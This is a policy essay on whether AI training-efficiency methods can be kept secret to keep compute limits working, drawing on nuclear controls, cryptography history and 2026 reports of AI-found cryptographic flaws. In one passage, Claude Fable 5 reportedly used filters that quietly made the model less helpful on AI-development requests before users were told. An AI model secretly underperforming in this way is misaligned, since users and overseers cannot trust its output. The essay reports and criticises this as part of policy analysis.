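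AI is also easier to copy than nuclear technology. Khan's buyers had the designs but still had to assemble thousands of machines and find uranium to put in them. Anyone can copy a training method in seconds, and anyone who copies an open-weight model doesn't need to train one at all. Releasing a model's weights is like giving away enriched uranium, except that a uranium supplier would eventually run out.

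Nuclear controls also benefit from a fairly clear boundary between civilian and military use. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, while a model that helps scientists design drugs might also help someone design a poison. The nuclear boundary isn't perfect, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material, but governments can measure how enriched the uranium is. Under their guidelines, nuclear suppliers ask buyers of enrichment plants to promise never to enrich above 20 percent. No comparable measurement separates safe from dangerous uses of a language model.

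Secrecy about enrichment also affected fewer people and industries than secrecy about AI methods would. By the end of 1966, no more than about 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge work. Tens of thousands of people write AI papers, and most of their work has nothing to do with weapons. Enrichment had one main civilian customer, the nuclear power industry, whereas almost every part of the economy could use a cheaper way to train AI models.

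Compliance is easier to verify for nuclear materials than for chips. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, compare it with a plant's records and test surfaces for traces of enrichment. An inspector can count chips, but can't tell which models they have trained unless someone builds in a way to record it. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can also offer reactors and fuel to countries that accept inspections. A government could offer chips on similar terms, but the offer would lose its appeal as better methods let developers manage with the chips they already have.

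### Criticism of the analogy

Some critics reject nuclear controls as a model for AI policy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has far more uses and no input that governments can withhold as they can enriched uranium. It also argues that the benefits of AI grow gradually as models improve, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. The article lists smuggling, the expected spread of advanced chipmaking to other countries, and better algorithms as reasons why chips may not remain a lasting constraint.

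Sastry and colleagues would dispute the second point, since their case for governing compute relies on the ability to deny people access to chips. Klyman and Piliero are skeptical of the nuclear analogy in general, but they accept that both technologies depend on limited physical inputs and that governments could use compute to control who builds the most advanced models. They doubt controls could contain a model after its release.

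The history of enrichment weakens the contrast between uranium and chips. Uranium ore is fairly common, but enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment is difficult. Governments kept it difficult partly by hiding the better methods. Chips, too, are scarce because few companies know how to make them. A critic can fairly reply that governments would find it much harder to hide methods for using chips well, since so many people already work on those methods.

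The point about gradual advantages matters less if the aim is a relative lead. When each additional chip brings some benefit, limiting a rival's chips puts the rival at some disadvantage, even if it can still build useful models. AI Frontiers itself says that export controls can delay competitors from catching up. A government that wants an absolute limit needs much more, because it must keep the capability out of reach for as long as that capability is dangerous.

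Both groups of critics propose other models. AI Frontiers prefers technical standards and existing regulators, such as those for aviation and medicine. Klyman and Piliero suggest agreements about behavior, like the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid dangerous maneuvers at sea. Such agreements don't depend on keeping a technology scarce, so a published efficiency gain would not undermine them directly. But they work best between a few governments that can watch each other, and efficiency gains give small groups capabilities that only governments and large companies used to have.

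Kemp's advice to work on motives has a similar limitation. Most countries can do without nuclear weapons, and their neighbors are relieved when they do. Persuading countries to forgo capable AI would be much harder, because they want it for medicine, business and research as well as for military power.

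## The cryptographic precedent and the events of 2026

When centrifuge designs leaked, governments could still restrict the parts needed to build the machines, but in cryptography the sensitive item is often an algorithm that anyone can copy. Cryptography also resembles AI efficiency research mathematically. A code is secure if breaking it would take more computation than any attacker can perform. A better attack reduces that computation, just as a better training method reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability.

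Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the US government and breaks those of other countries, employed many of the leading American experts. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption. Anyone can encode a message with a key that the recipient has made public, but only the recipient holds the key that decodes it. RSA, the first practical version available to the public, followed in 1977. As AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains, RSA relies on two prime numbers being easy to multiply but very difficult to recover from their product.

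### The NSA and the academics

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers. He warned that presenting cryptography papers at its conferences might violate arms export law, which covered encryption equipment and technical data about it. Meyer wrote as a private member, and the NSA denied asking him to write. At a symposium that October, Hellman presented his students' work himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The government prosecuted nobody. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that it would be unconstitutional to require licenses for publishing cryptographic ideas that scientists had developed without government help.

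The government had firmer authority over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defense agency can ask the Patent Office for a secrecy order on a patent application, even if the inventor has never worked for the government. An inventor who then discloses the invention can go to prison for up to two years. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Both cases drew press attention, and the government lifted the orders within months.

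Secrecy orders apply only to inventions for which someone seeks a patent, and they may come too late. In 1987 the US Army obtained an order on a method that Israeli researchers had invented for proving one's identity without revealing a secret. The researchers had already presented the method at conferences, and the government soon withdrew the order. Most AI researchers post their methods without applying for a patent first, so secrecy orders would miss most efficiency gains.

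The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wanted a more dependable arrangement. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary review in which authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA would ask for changes if it saw a danger and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. A committee with a majority from outside the NSA could advise on disputes, but authors would remain free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the NSA had not shown that open research was doing harm.

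The NSA reportedly received around 200 papers during the 1980s and objected to only a handful. This doesn't show whether the scheme worked, because few of the papers may have been sensitive, or researchers may not have submitted the most sensitive ones. Cryptographers had meanwhile started their own annual conferences, which did not require review, and the scheme gradually fell out of use.

A case from 1989 shows how little the NSA could do to suppress a paper once copies were circulating. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977, had written a paper on fast encryption software, and the agency persuaded Xerox not to publish it. Someone who had received the paper for comment gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who posted it on the internet.

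In January 1982, Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told a meeting of scientists that fields such as computer hardware and software should accept similar reviews or risk restrictions from Congress. Later that year, a National Academy of Sciences panel rejected broad controls and recommended leaving most university research unrestricted.

### Bernstein and the export rules

The government kept its export controls on encryption products. In the early 1990s American companies could generally export mass-market software only with keys of about 40 bits, which gives roughly a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student broke one such key in eight days with about 120 workstations.

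Source code was harder to classify than a finished product. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed an arms export license. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a restriction on speech before publication). An appeals court panel agreed 2–1 in *Bernstein v. United States* in 1999. The full court then withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case.

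Before it could do so, the government rewrote the rules in January 2000. Companies could now export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and programmers could post publicly available source code if they notified the government. Industry had lobbied for the change because foreign competitors were selling strong encryption that American companies could not export. A judge dismissed the rest of Bernstein's case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against him.

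Bernstein's case left no binding appeals court ruling on whether the government may require a license to publish code. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but recognized that national security could justify some regulation. A law requiring licenses for papers and code on efficient AI training would probably face a First Amendment challenge, and the government could not be sure of winning.

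The old rules also did lasting damage to security. Many websites kept supporting the weak export versions for compatibility long after they had any reason to. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick browsers into using these versions and then break the encryption for about $100 in rented computing.

### Findings published and withheld in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies were still publishing the weaknesses their models found. In July, Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets a recipient check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate standard for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand the quantum computers that could one day break RSA. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that an unreleased Claude model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and reduced the work needed to break the smallest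 test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸.

That is a 67-million-fold efficiency gain. At g = 3, the compute needed for an AI capability would take 16 years to fall by the same factor. Publishing the flaw put few users at risk because HAWK was still under evaluation. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme. They could have used longer keys instead, but Anthropic noted that doubling the key size would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, thought this "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at codebreaking, because researchers could use it to test the new standards.

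In early November, Google DeepMind announced two results on RSA with 1024-bit keys, an old length that some systems still use. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge signatures and found a more efficient way to factor keys. Keys of 2048 bits and longer remained secure.

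By late November rumors were spreading that an AI company had broken the 2048-bit version. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claim. On November 30 Anthropic published theoretical papers on the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, but the main attack they described was far too slow to threaten keys of practical size. Anthropic had first shown drafts to the US government and outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members work at institutions such as MIT and Stanford.

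Even this limited sharing led to a leak. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an entrepreneur who said he had been briefed posted a scrambled version of one paper's title, and others decoded it the next morning.

The more serious findings were not in these papers. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and described these and quantum computing together as "a significant threat." In a joint statement that day with two other federal offices, it said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat." These descriptions may both be accurate, since a flaw can be serious before anyone can exploit it, but the difference confused even experts. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning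 Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the faster move.

Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

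### What is confirmed about the NSA's request

The companies' statement doesn't mention a pause in research. Reports of one come from unnamed sources. *The New York Times* reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Axios reported on December 6 that the Trump administration had asked the leading companies to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them did (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*).

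Reuters went further in a report that Geo News published on December 7 as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. They also said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

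| Claim | Evidence by December 7, 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately | Their joint statement |
| AI companies disclosed findings to the government | Statements by the companies and federal agencies |
| The companies consulted the government about disclosure | Their joint statement |
| The government asked for a pause | Unnamed sources in three news reports |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused | Unnamed sources at Reuters; Axios was unsure |
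| The NSA may require clearances and a first look | Two unnamed sources at Reuters |
| The flaw affects a common type of encryption called P-256 | Outside experts' inference and an unnamed source |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming government control when he said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research and "who sees what when." In the remarks Reuters quoted, he did not confirm a pause. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' questions.

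Most outside experts can't judge whether the secrecy is justified. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the people who know the details are apparently sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to information if they spoke. Soghoian also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret for its own use. There is no public evidence that it did, but the agency both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it has a conflict of interest in deciding what others should know. A government office that reviewed AI efficiency research could have a similar conflict if its own developers, or companies it favored, could use the methods it asked others to withhold.

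### A flaw with a remedy and a gain without one

Delaying the publication of a cryptographic flaw gives users time to replace the vulnerable method. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain P-256 keys on March 15, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Systems that have switched no longer depend on the flaw staying secret, so once enough have done so, researchers can publish it with little risk.

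Changing the encryption is only a partial remedy. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later, and changing the encryption now will not protect those copies. Some devices also check their built-in software with algorithms that are difficult to update, so their owners may need new hardware.

Still, defenders in cryptography can offset a faster attack more easily than a government limiting compute can offset more efficient AI training. With a well-designed cipher, each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try and adds almost no work for the user. Ten extra bits make the search about 1,000 times longer. To cancel a 1,000-fold efficiency gain in AI training, a government would have to cut the restricted actor's chips by a factor of 1,000, but the actor in the worked case has only sixteen chips.

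An efficiency gain remains useful to anyone who learns it, whenever they learn it, because it doesn't exploit a mistake that someone can correct. A short delay in publishing a single method can therefore achieve nothing. At g = 3, the limit in the worked case lasts 5.7 years, and an additional method with a tenfold gain would shorten that to about 3.6 years. If the inventor withholds the method for six months and nobody else finds it, the sixteen chips are still too few when it appears, and the limit still fails after about 3.6 years. Withholding it for four years would extend the limit by only about five months. A delay helps if the limit would otherwise fail during the delay, or if the delay applies to all new methods, as in the earlier calculation of a one-year lag.

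Governments and companies could also use the delay to build defenses against the capability, such as by repairing software. These repairs last, so the delay helps much as it does in cryptography. But somebody has to make them, and an efficiency gain comes with no equivalent of the NSA's list of systems to replace.

The December warning showed that officials can prompt people to act without publishing the method behind the danger. An AI developer could likewise tell a regulator how large an efficiency gain is without explaining how it works, and the regulator could lower a compute threshold in response. Such a warning would still reveal some information. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance named encryption methods to remove, including some that websites commonly use. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from that list that the hidden discovery might be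 a way to attack P-256 and similar methods without a quantum computer. Similarly, if a regulator suddenly lowered a threshold tenfold, competitors would learn that a tenfold gain was possible.

### How long such a secret lasts

Some cryptographic secrets have lasted for years. A mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ devised the equivalent of RSA in 1973, four years before outsiders developed it in the United States, and GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997. IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, in 1974 and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Two Israeli researchers independently discovered and published it around 1990, about sixteen years later.

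In 2026 two companies independently found weaknesses within what they call "recent months." They have not said whether the weaknesses were exactly the same, or which company was first. Independent discovery should be more common now, because several companies can give the same well-known problem to similarly capable models. Other researchers also have a better idea of where to look once they know from a warning that a weakness exists.

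Quantum computing provides some weaker evidence. Google had withheld details of a more efficient way to attack a common signature scheme, and Coinlive reported a start-up founder's claim that two students had used AI agents to reproduce about 80 percent of the result in a weekend. He was promoting his own company's research, and the last 20 percent may be the hardest part. Two overlapping discoveries also don't give a reliable average, because discoveries that nobody has repeated are more likely to remain secret.

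The NSA can reach the leading American companies with a few telephone calls, but it has no authority over Chinese ones. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind. If that estimate applies to codebreaking, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead, though longer estimates of four to nine months leave more time. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters the effort was doomed for the same reason.

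They may be right about permanent secrecy, but a short delay can still be worthwhile if companies replace vulnerable encryption before attackers rediscover the flaw. Pausing research differs from withholding a finished result. A pause may slow American companies in finding further weaknesses, including those that defenders most need to know about, while foreign researchers continue.

How long an AI efficiency method is likely to stay secret depends on the size of the experiment needed to show that it works. Barnett's catalog suggests that many people could rediscover a technique that needs only a small experiment. Few groups could independently confirm an advantage that appears only on a very large cluster, so an agreement among a handful of companies might protect such a technique for longer. But this agreement would cost those companies more than a pause in codebreaking, because cheaper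 training and better models are central to their business and they don't sell attacks on encryption.

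## Can efficiency methods be kept secret?

AI companies already hide many of their training methods, without an agreement between them or a request from a government. How much this helps a limit on compute depends on how long the methods stay hidden. One drawback of secrecy is that governments find it harder to tell how much compute a dangerous capability now needs.

### What the leading companies still publish

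OpenAI described GPT-3 in enough detail for another developer to attempt a copy. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for eight models, the largest with 175 billion parameters. It also lists the five sources of training text, with the share of each, and names the chips. Training compute for the largest model comes to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, using the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token and the 300 billion training tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists almost the same figure.

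OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is much less informative. It describes the model as a Transformer trained on public and licensed text and refined with human feedback, but gives no further details of its design or training. It does report that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Such predictions can help a developer avoid expensive failed runs, but OpenAI did not explain how it had made training so predictable.

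| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld | Not given | Not given |
| Design | Full table | "Transformer-style" | Not given | Not given |
| Training text | Five sources, with sizes and shares | Public and licensed | "Diverse datasets" | Web pages, other datasets, text written by models |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Withheld | Not given | Not given |

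Companies now release a system card, a long document mostly about safety tests, with each major model. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs. Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, covers training data and methods in four short paragraphs.

Some information becomes public in other ways. OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. If those chips were as fast as H100s and ran for three months at 40 percent of peak speed, they performed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true figure could be several times higher, since newer chips are faster. EU law also requires a summary of the training data, which OpenAI provides in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

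Google DeepMind kept publishing freely for longer than OpenAI. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before publishing. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher from the article: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing, but in January 2026 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, acknowledged that commercial pressure was limiting what companies could share (Albergotti, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*,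 2026).

Companies still publish research in some areas that matter to hardware controls. In 2023, DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method for training one model on several poorly connected clusters, and they published an improved version in early 2025. Methods like this could make a large training run harder for inspectors to find, because its chips need not be in one place. The most detailed accounts of how to train a leading model now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

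### Commercial secrecy and secrecy for safety

OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding GPT-4's details. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is behind a company's secrecy, but the two should lead to different choices. A company protecting its profits hides whatever helps competitors and can publish once they have caught up. If its concern were danger, it would hide methods that help small groups build harmful models, even if competitors had no use for those methods, and it would have less reason to hide them from a regulator.

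DeepMind's six-month embargo looks mainly commercial, since a fixed period has no obvious connection to how dangerous a method is. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company also held back work that showed weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's. Withholding those results does nothing to keep efficient training methods from spreading.

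Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has automatic filters that stop it from helping with frontier AI development, including software for distributed training. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards. But the filters may also serve a commercial purpose. Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it calls the filters "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the system card.

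Anthropic at first described measures that would make Claude less effective on such requests. Willison (2026) drew attention to them in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called them the damaging part of Anthropic's safety story. Two days after the release, Anthropic changed the system so that an older model answers these requests instead, and users of its apps are told when this happens.

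When companies keep efficiency methods secret, they help a limit on compute stay effective, whatever their motive. But a government can't rely on commercial secrecy, because a company may publish a dangerous method as soon as hiding it is no longer profitable.

### Why methods are harder to protect than models

The most thorough study of how to protect AI methods comes from RAND, an American research organization. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. This includes methods for training a model, improving it afterward, and running it cheaply.

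A finished model's weights are a large file, and a company can keep every copy on a few guarded servers. An algorithmic insight is harder to contain because it may be in code, documents, slides and the memories of dozens of people at once. Some of the most valuable insights are also among the quickest to explain. Participants in the study thought someone could give away an idea as important as the Transformer in a phone call or a conversation at a party.

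Stolen weights can be used immediately, but applying a stolen method takes chips, data and engineers. Chip controls therefore reduce the damage from a leaked method. But a method can improve every model the thief trains afterward, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model.

The team studied how insights might leak by reviewing existing research and consulting 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. It also held eight interviews. The experts judged how feasible each kind of theft would be for different attackers and how well a company could prevent it. The team then did a gap analysis, comparing the two judgments to find where the proposed defenses were too weak or stricter than necessary.

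The study identifies 44 routes by which insights can leak. Of these, 38 come from an earlier RAND study of model weights and six are new, such as secrets leaving with former employees. Some involve breaking into computers, and others involve suppliers, surveillance or access to buildings. The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal too much at a conference.

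Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with up to $1,000 | Basic computer security | Small |
| 2 | Lone professionals with up to $10,000 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it | Small |
| 3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and insiders | Formal compartments, monitoring for insider threats | Noticeable |
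| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Isolated networks, limits on travel and remote work | Changes how the company operates |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Government-style clearances, no remote work, housing on site | Severe |

The central idea is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that each employee learns only the part their job requires. A spy or careless employee can then reveal only that part. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

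Limiting what each engineer knows about the others' work is difficult in AI research because the parts of a model affect each other. In the MIT ablation experiments, four changes together produced a much smaller gain than their separate gains implied. An engineer who improves one part without knowing about the others may waste months. According to the study, levels 4 and 5 require major sacrifices in productivity, and companies may need government help to vet staff and build secure facilities. The study doesn't identify which methods deserve such protection.

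The expert judgments are better evidence of which leaks to worry about than of how often leaks happen. Most of the 20 participants came from security, and only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. Their backgrounds also influenced their answers. Former intelligence specialists mostly considered advanced physical protection essential against states, while some cybersecurity experts doubted it was worth the cost. The study did not test the five levels in working companies, so it can't show how much longer a method would stay secret at level 4 than at level 2.

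*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still listed how to protect algorithmic secrets, and the government's role in doing so, among the open research questions.

### How long a method stays secret

The recent case with the clearest dates is the method behind reasoning models. It stayed secret for a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, until DeepSeek published its own method with R1. OpenAI must have known the method for some time before the release, so the total period of secrecy was longer. DeepSeek may also have used a somewhat different method or learned from o1's answers.

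Chinese developers trail American ones by four to nine months, and part of that delay must come from having fewer chips. American secrets as a whole therefore probably provide a lead of less than nine months, unless distillation is hiding a larger disadvantage. Individual methods could stay secret much longer, especially if they leave no visible trace in a product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some insights to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

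If all new methods stayed secret for six months, the limit in the worked case would last about 6.2 years instead of 5.7 at g = 3, and 2.7 years instead of 2.2 at g = 16.

Researchers take what they know to their next employer. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites the data firm Zeki's analysis of 20,900 technical staff at ten companies. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. In June 2026, a leader of Google's Gemini project left for OpenAI and a Nobel laureate left for Anthropic within a day of each other.

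Albergotti often hears from people at top companies that staff change jobs so quickly that the research might as well be published. This may be true among companies that hire from each other, but it is less true of a small group with sixteen chips, which can't match their salaries. Staff movement can therefore spread a method among the leading companies without it reaching the actors that a compute limit is meant to restrain.

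Secrecy may also encourage people to leave. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules. Staff also mentioned higher pay elsewhere, low morale and shares in companies about to go public, so the effect of the rules alone is unclear.

An agreement among some companies not to publish a method can keep it secret for longer, even if it doesn't prevent rediscovery. Suppose one company keeps a method secret while five other groups look for it, and each would need five years on average to find it alone. If their chances are independent and constant over time, the first will find it after one year on average. If only two of the five publish what they find, the method becomes public after two and a half years on average. Each group that stays outside the agreement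 and publishes, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, shortens that time.

Users can sometimes infer part of a released model's design from its answers and speed. They can also learn that a capability is possible, as they did with o1. If a company releases the weights, anyone can read the design, including the number of layers and whether the model is a mixture of experts. The weights don't directly show how the company chose its training data or ran its reinforcement learning, so those methods will probably stay secret longer.

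Secrecy would make a compute limit last longer if it also slowed discovery. Hassabis believes that the decline in open research is holding back progress, though he gave Albergotti no figure. If secrecy reduced g from 3 to 2.5, the limit in the worked case would last 6.8 years, which would gain more time than a six-month delay.

### What secrecy costs

Outside reviewers need inside access to a company to check its claims, but the company may fear that they will reveal its methods. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over reviewers' publications in early October 2026. Both had promised the previous month that reviewers would be free to publish their main findings. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the reviewers and barring reviewers from working at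 two companies at once.

Anthropic replied that reviewers it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new reviewers. OpenAI said that it was not seeking a veto over entire reports, although it normally removes confidential details. Reviewers may disclose that OpenAI has made substantial cuts, which at least lets readers know that something is missing.

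Safety researchers outside the companies can't easily tell whether a model's behavior comes from its data, its design or its reinforcement learning if the companies keep all three secret. They can study open-weight models instead, but these are usually some months behind. Strict compartments could cause the same problem inside a company, because a safety team may need to know about every stage of training to explain a failure, and compartments are meant to prevent anyone from knowing that much.

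Secrecy also gives more power to the companies that already have the most compute. A company with ten times a follower's chips and private methods that are three times as efficient can train as if it had thirty times the follower's chips. This helps an official who wants to preserve a lead over another country, but it also leaves fewer people able to check or compete with the leading company. Outsiders can't test unreleased models, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who believe that the gap between AI's power and human control over it is widening dangerously fast.

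Researchers estimate g from public models, so a government that relies on a compute limit may know how much compute a capability needs with published methods but not with the best private ones. If private methods are a year ahead, they need a third of the compute at g = 3, or a sixteenth at g = 16. A restricted actor that stole them could gain that whole advantage at once.

In the worked case, a one-year lag at g = 3 would extend the limit from 5.7 years to 6.7. If the methods leaked after six years, the sixteen chips would immediately be enough, and officials might still believe they had eight months left. Open publication weakens a limit sooner, but officials can see it happening.

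*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to let each other see all AI research, then negotiate bans on anything either considers dangerous. Regulators would avoid this kind of surprise because they would know far more about private methods than they do now. But efficient methods would also spread to everyone with access, so the plan would need some other way to keep them from actors outside the agreement.

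### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research would probably shorten the time that most methods stay secret. A company that knows only that a competitor has trained a better model could use thousands of copies of its own model to find out how. Methods that need only small experiments would be the easiest to rediscover. AI systems can already improve some training software. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 made a small model train about 70 times as fast, according to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*.

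That result doesn't mean AI research as a whole had sped up nearly as much. In June 2026 Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own research pace that it could attribute to AI, and judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The company has released stronger models since then.

Suppose AI makes both discovery and rediscovery twice as fast. At g = 3, the compute requirement would then fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and a secret that used to last a year would last six months. The leader's private methods would still be three times as efficient as the public ones, because the requirement would fall threefold in six months. But this advantage would delay a restricted actor by only six months. If the leader's AI systems were much better at research than everyone else's, the leader could discover methods faster than others caught up,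 and its private advantage would grow.

Automation could also make secrets easier to keep, because fewer people would need to know them and AI systems, unlike employees, don't leave to join competitors. But it also creates new ways to leak them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access might show an employee information from another compartment. If a company trained such an assistant on its private research, the weights could contain many of its methods. Anyone who stole the weights would then have both those methods and a system that can apply them.

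Companies can also restrict access to the AI systems that make discoveries, as Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 do. This may protect methods that nobody has found yet, which ordinary secrecy can't do. It works only until comparable models are available without the filters. If open-weight models continue to trail by several months, other developers will be able to start automating the same research after about the same delay, though those with few chips will still be limited to fewer experiments.

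## Proposals for handling efficiency research with dangerous uses

Companies decide which training methods to keep secret, and US law leaves them free to publish the rest. Proposals for changing this range from voluntary reviews to a treaty that would ban some research. Unlike chip controls, any restriction on research requires officials to judge an idea before anyone knows how much it will matter.

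### What US export law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes unclassified technology from the main US rules on civilian exports once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a paper on an open website is enough. Authors who intend to publish can also send a manuscript, including its algorithms, to coauthors, journal reviewers and conference organizers abroad.

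A related exclusion covers fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that such exclusions exist because controlling widely available information would be futile and would restrict legitimate research and public debate.

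Export rules can be stricter for a secret method than for a published one. If a company keeps a result proprietary, the rules may apply to it, and showing it to a foreign engineer may count as an export, though the company needs a license only if another rule requires one. If the company publishes the result, the rules no longer apply, even though publication also gives it to the developers that chip controls are meant to hold back.

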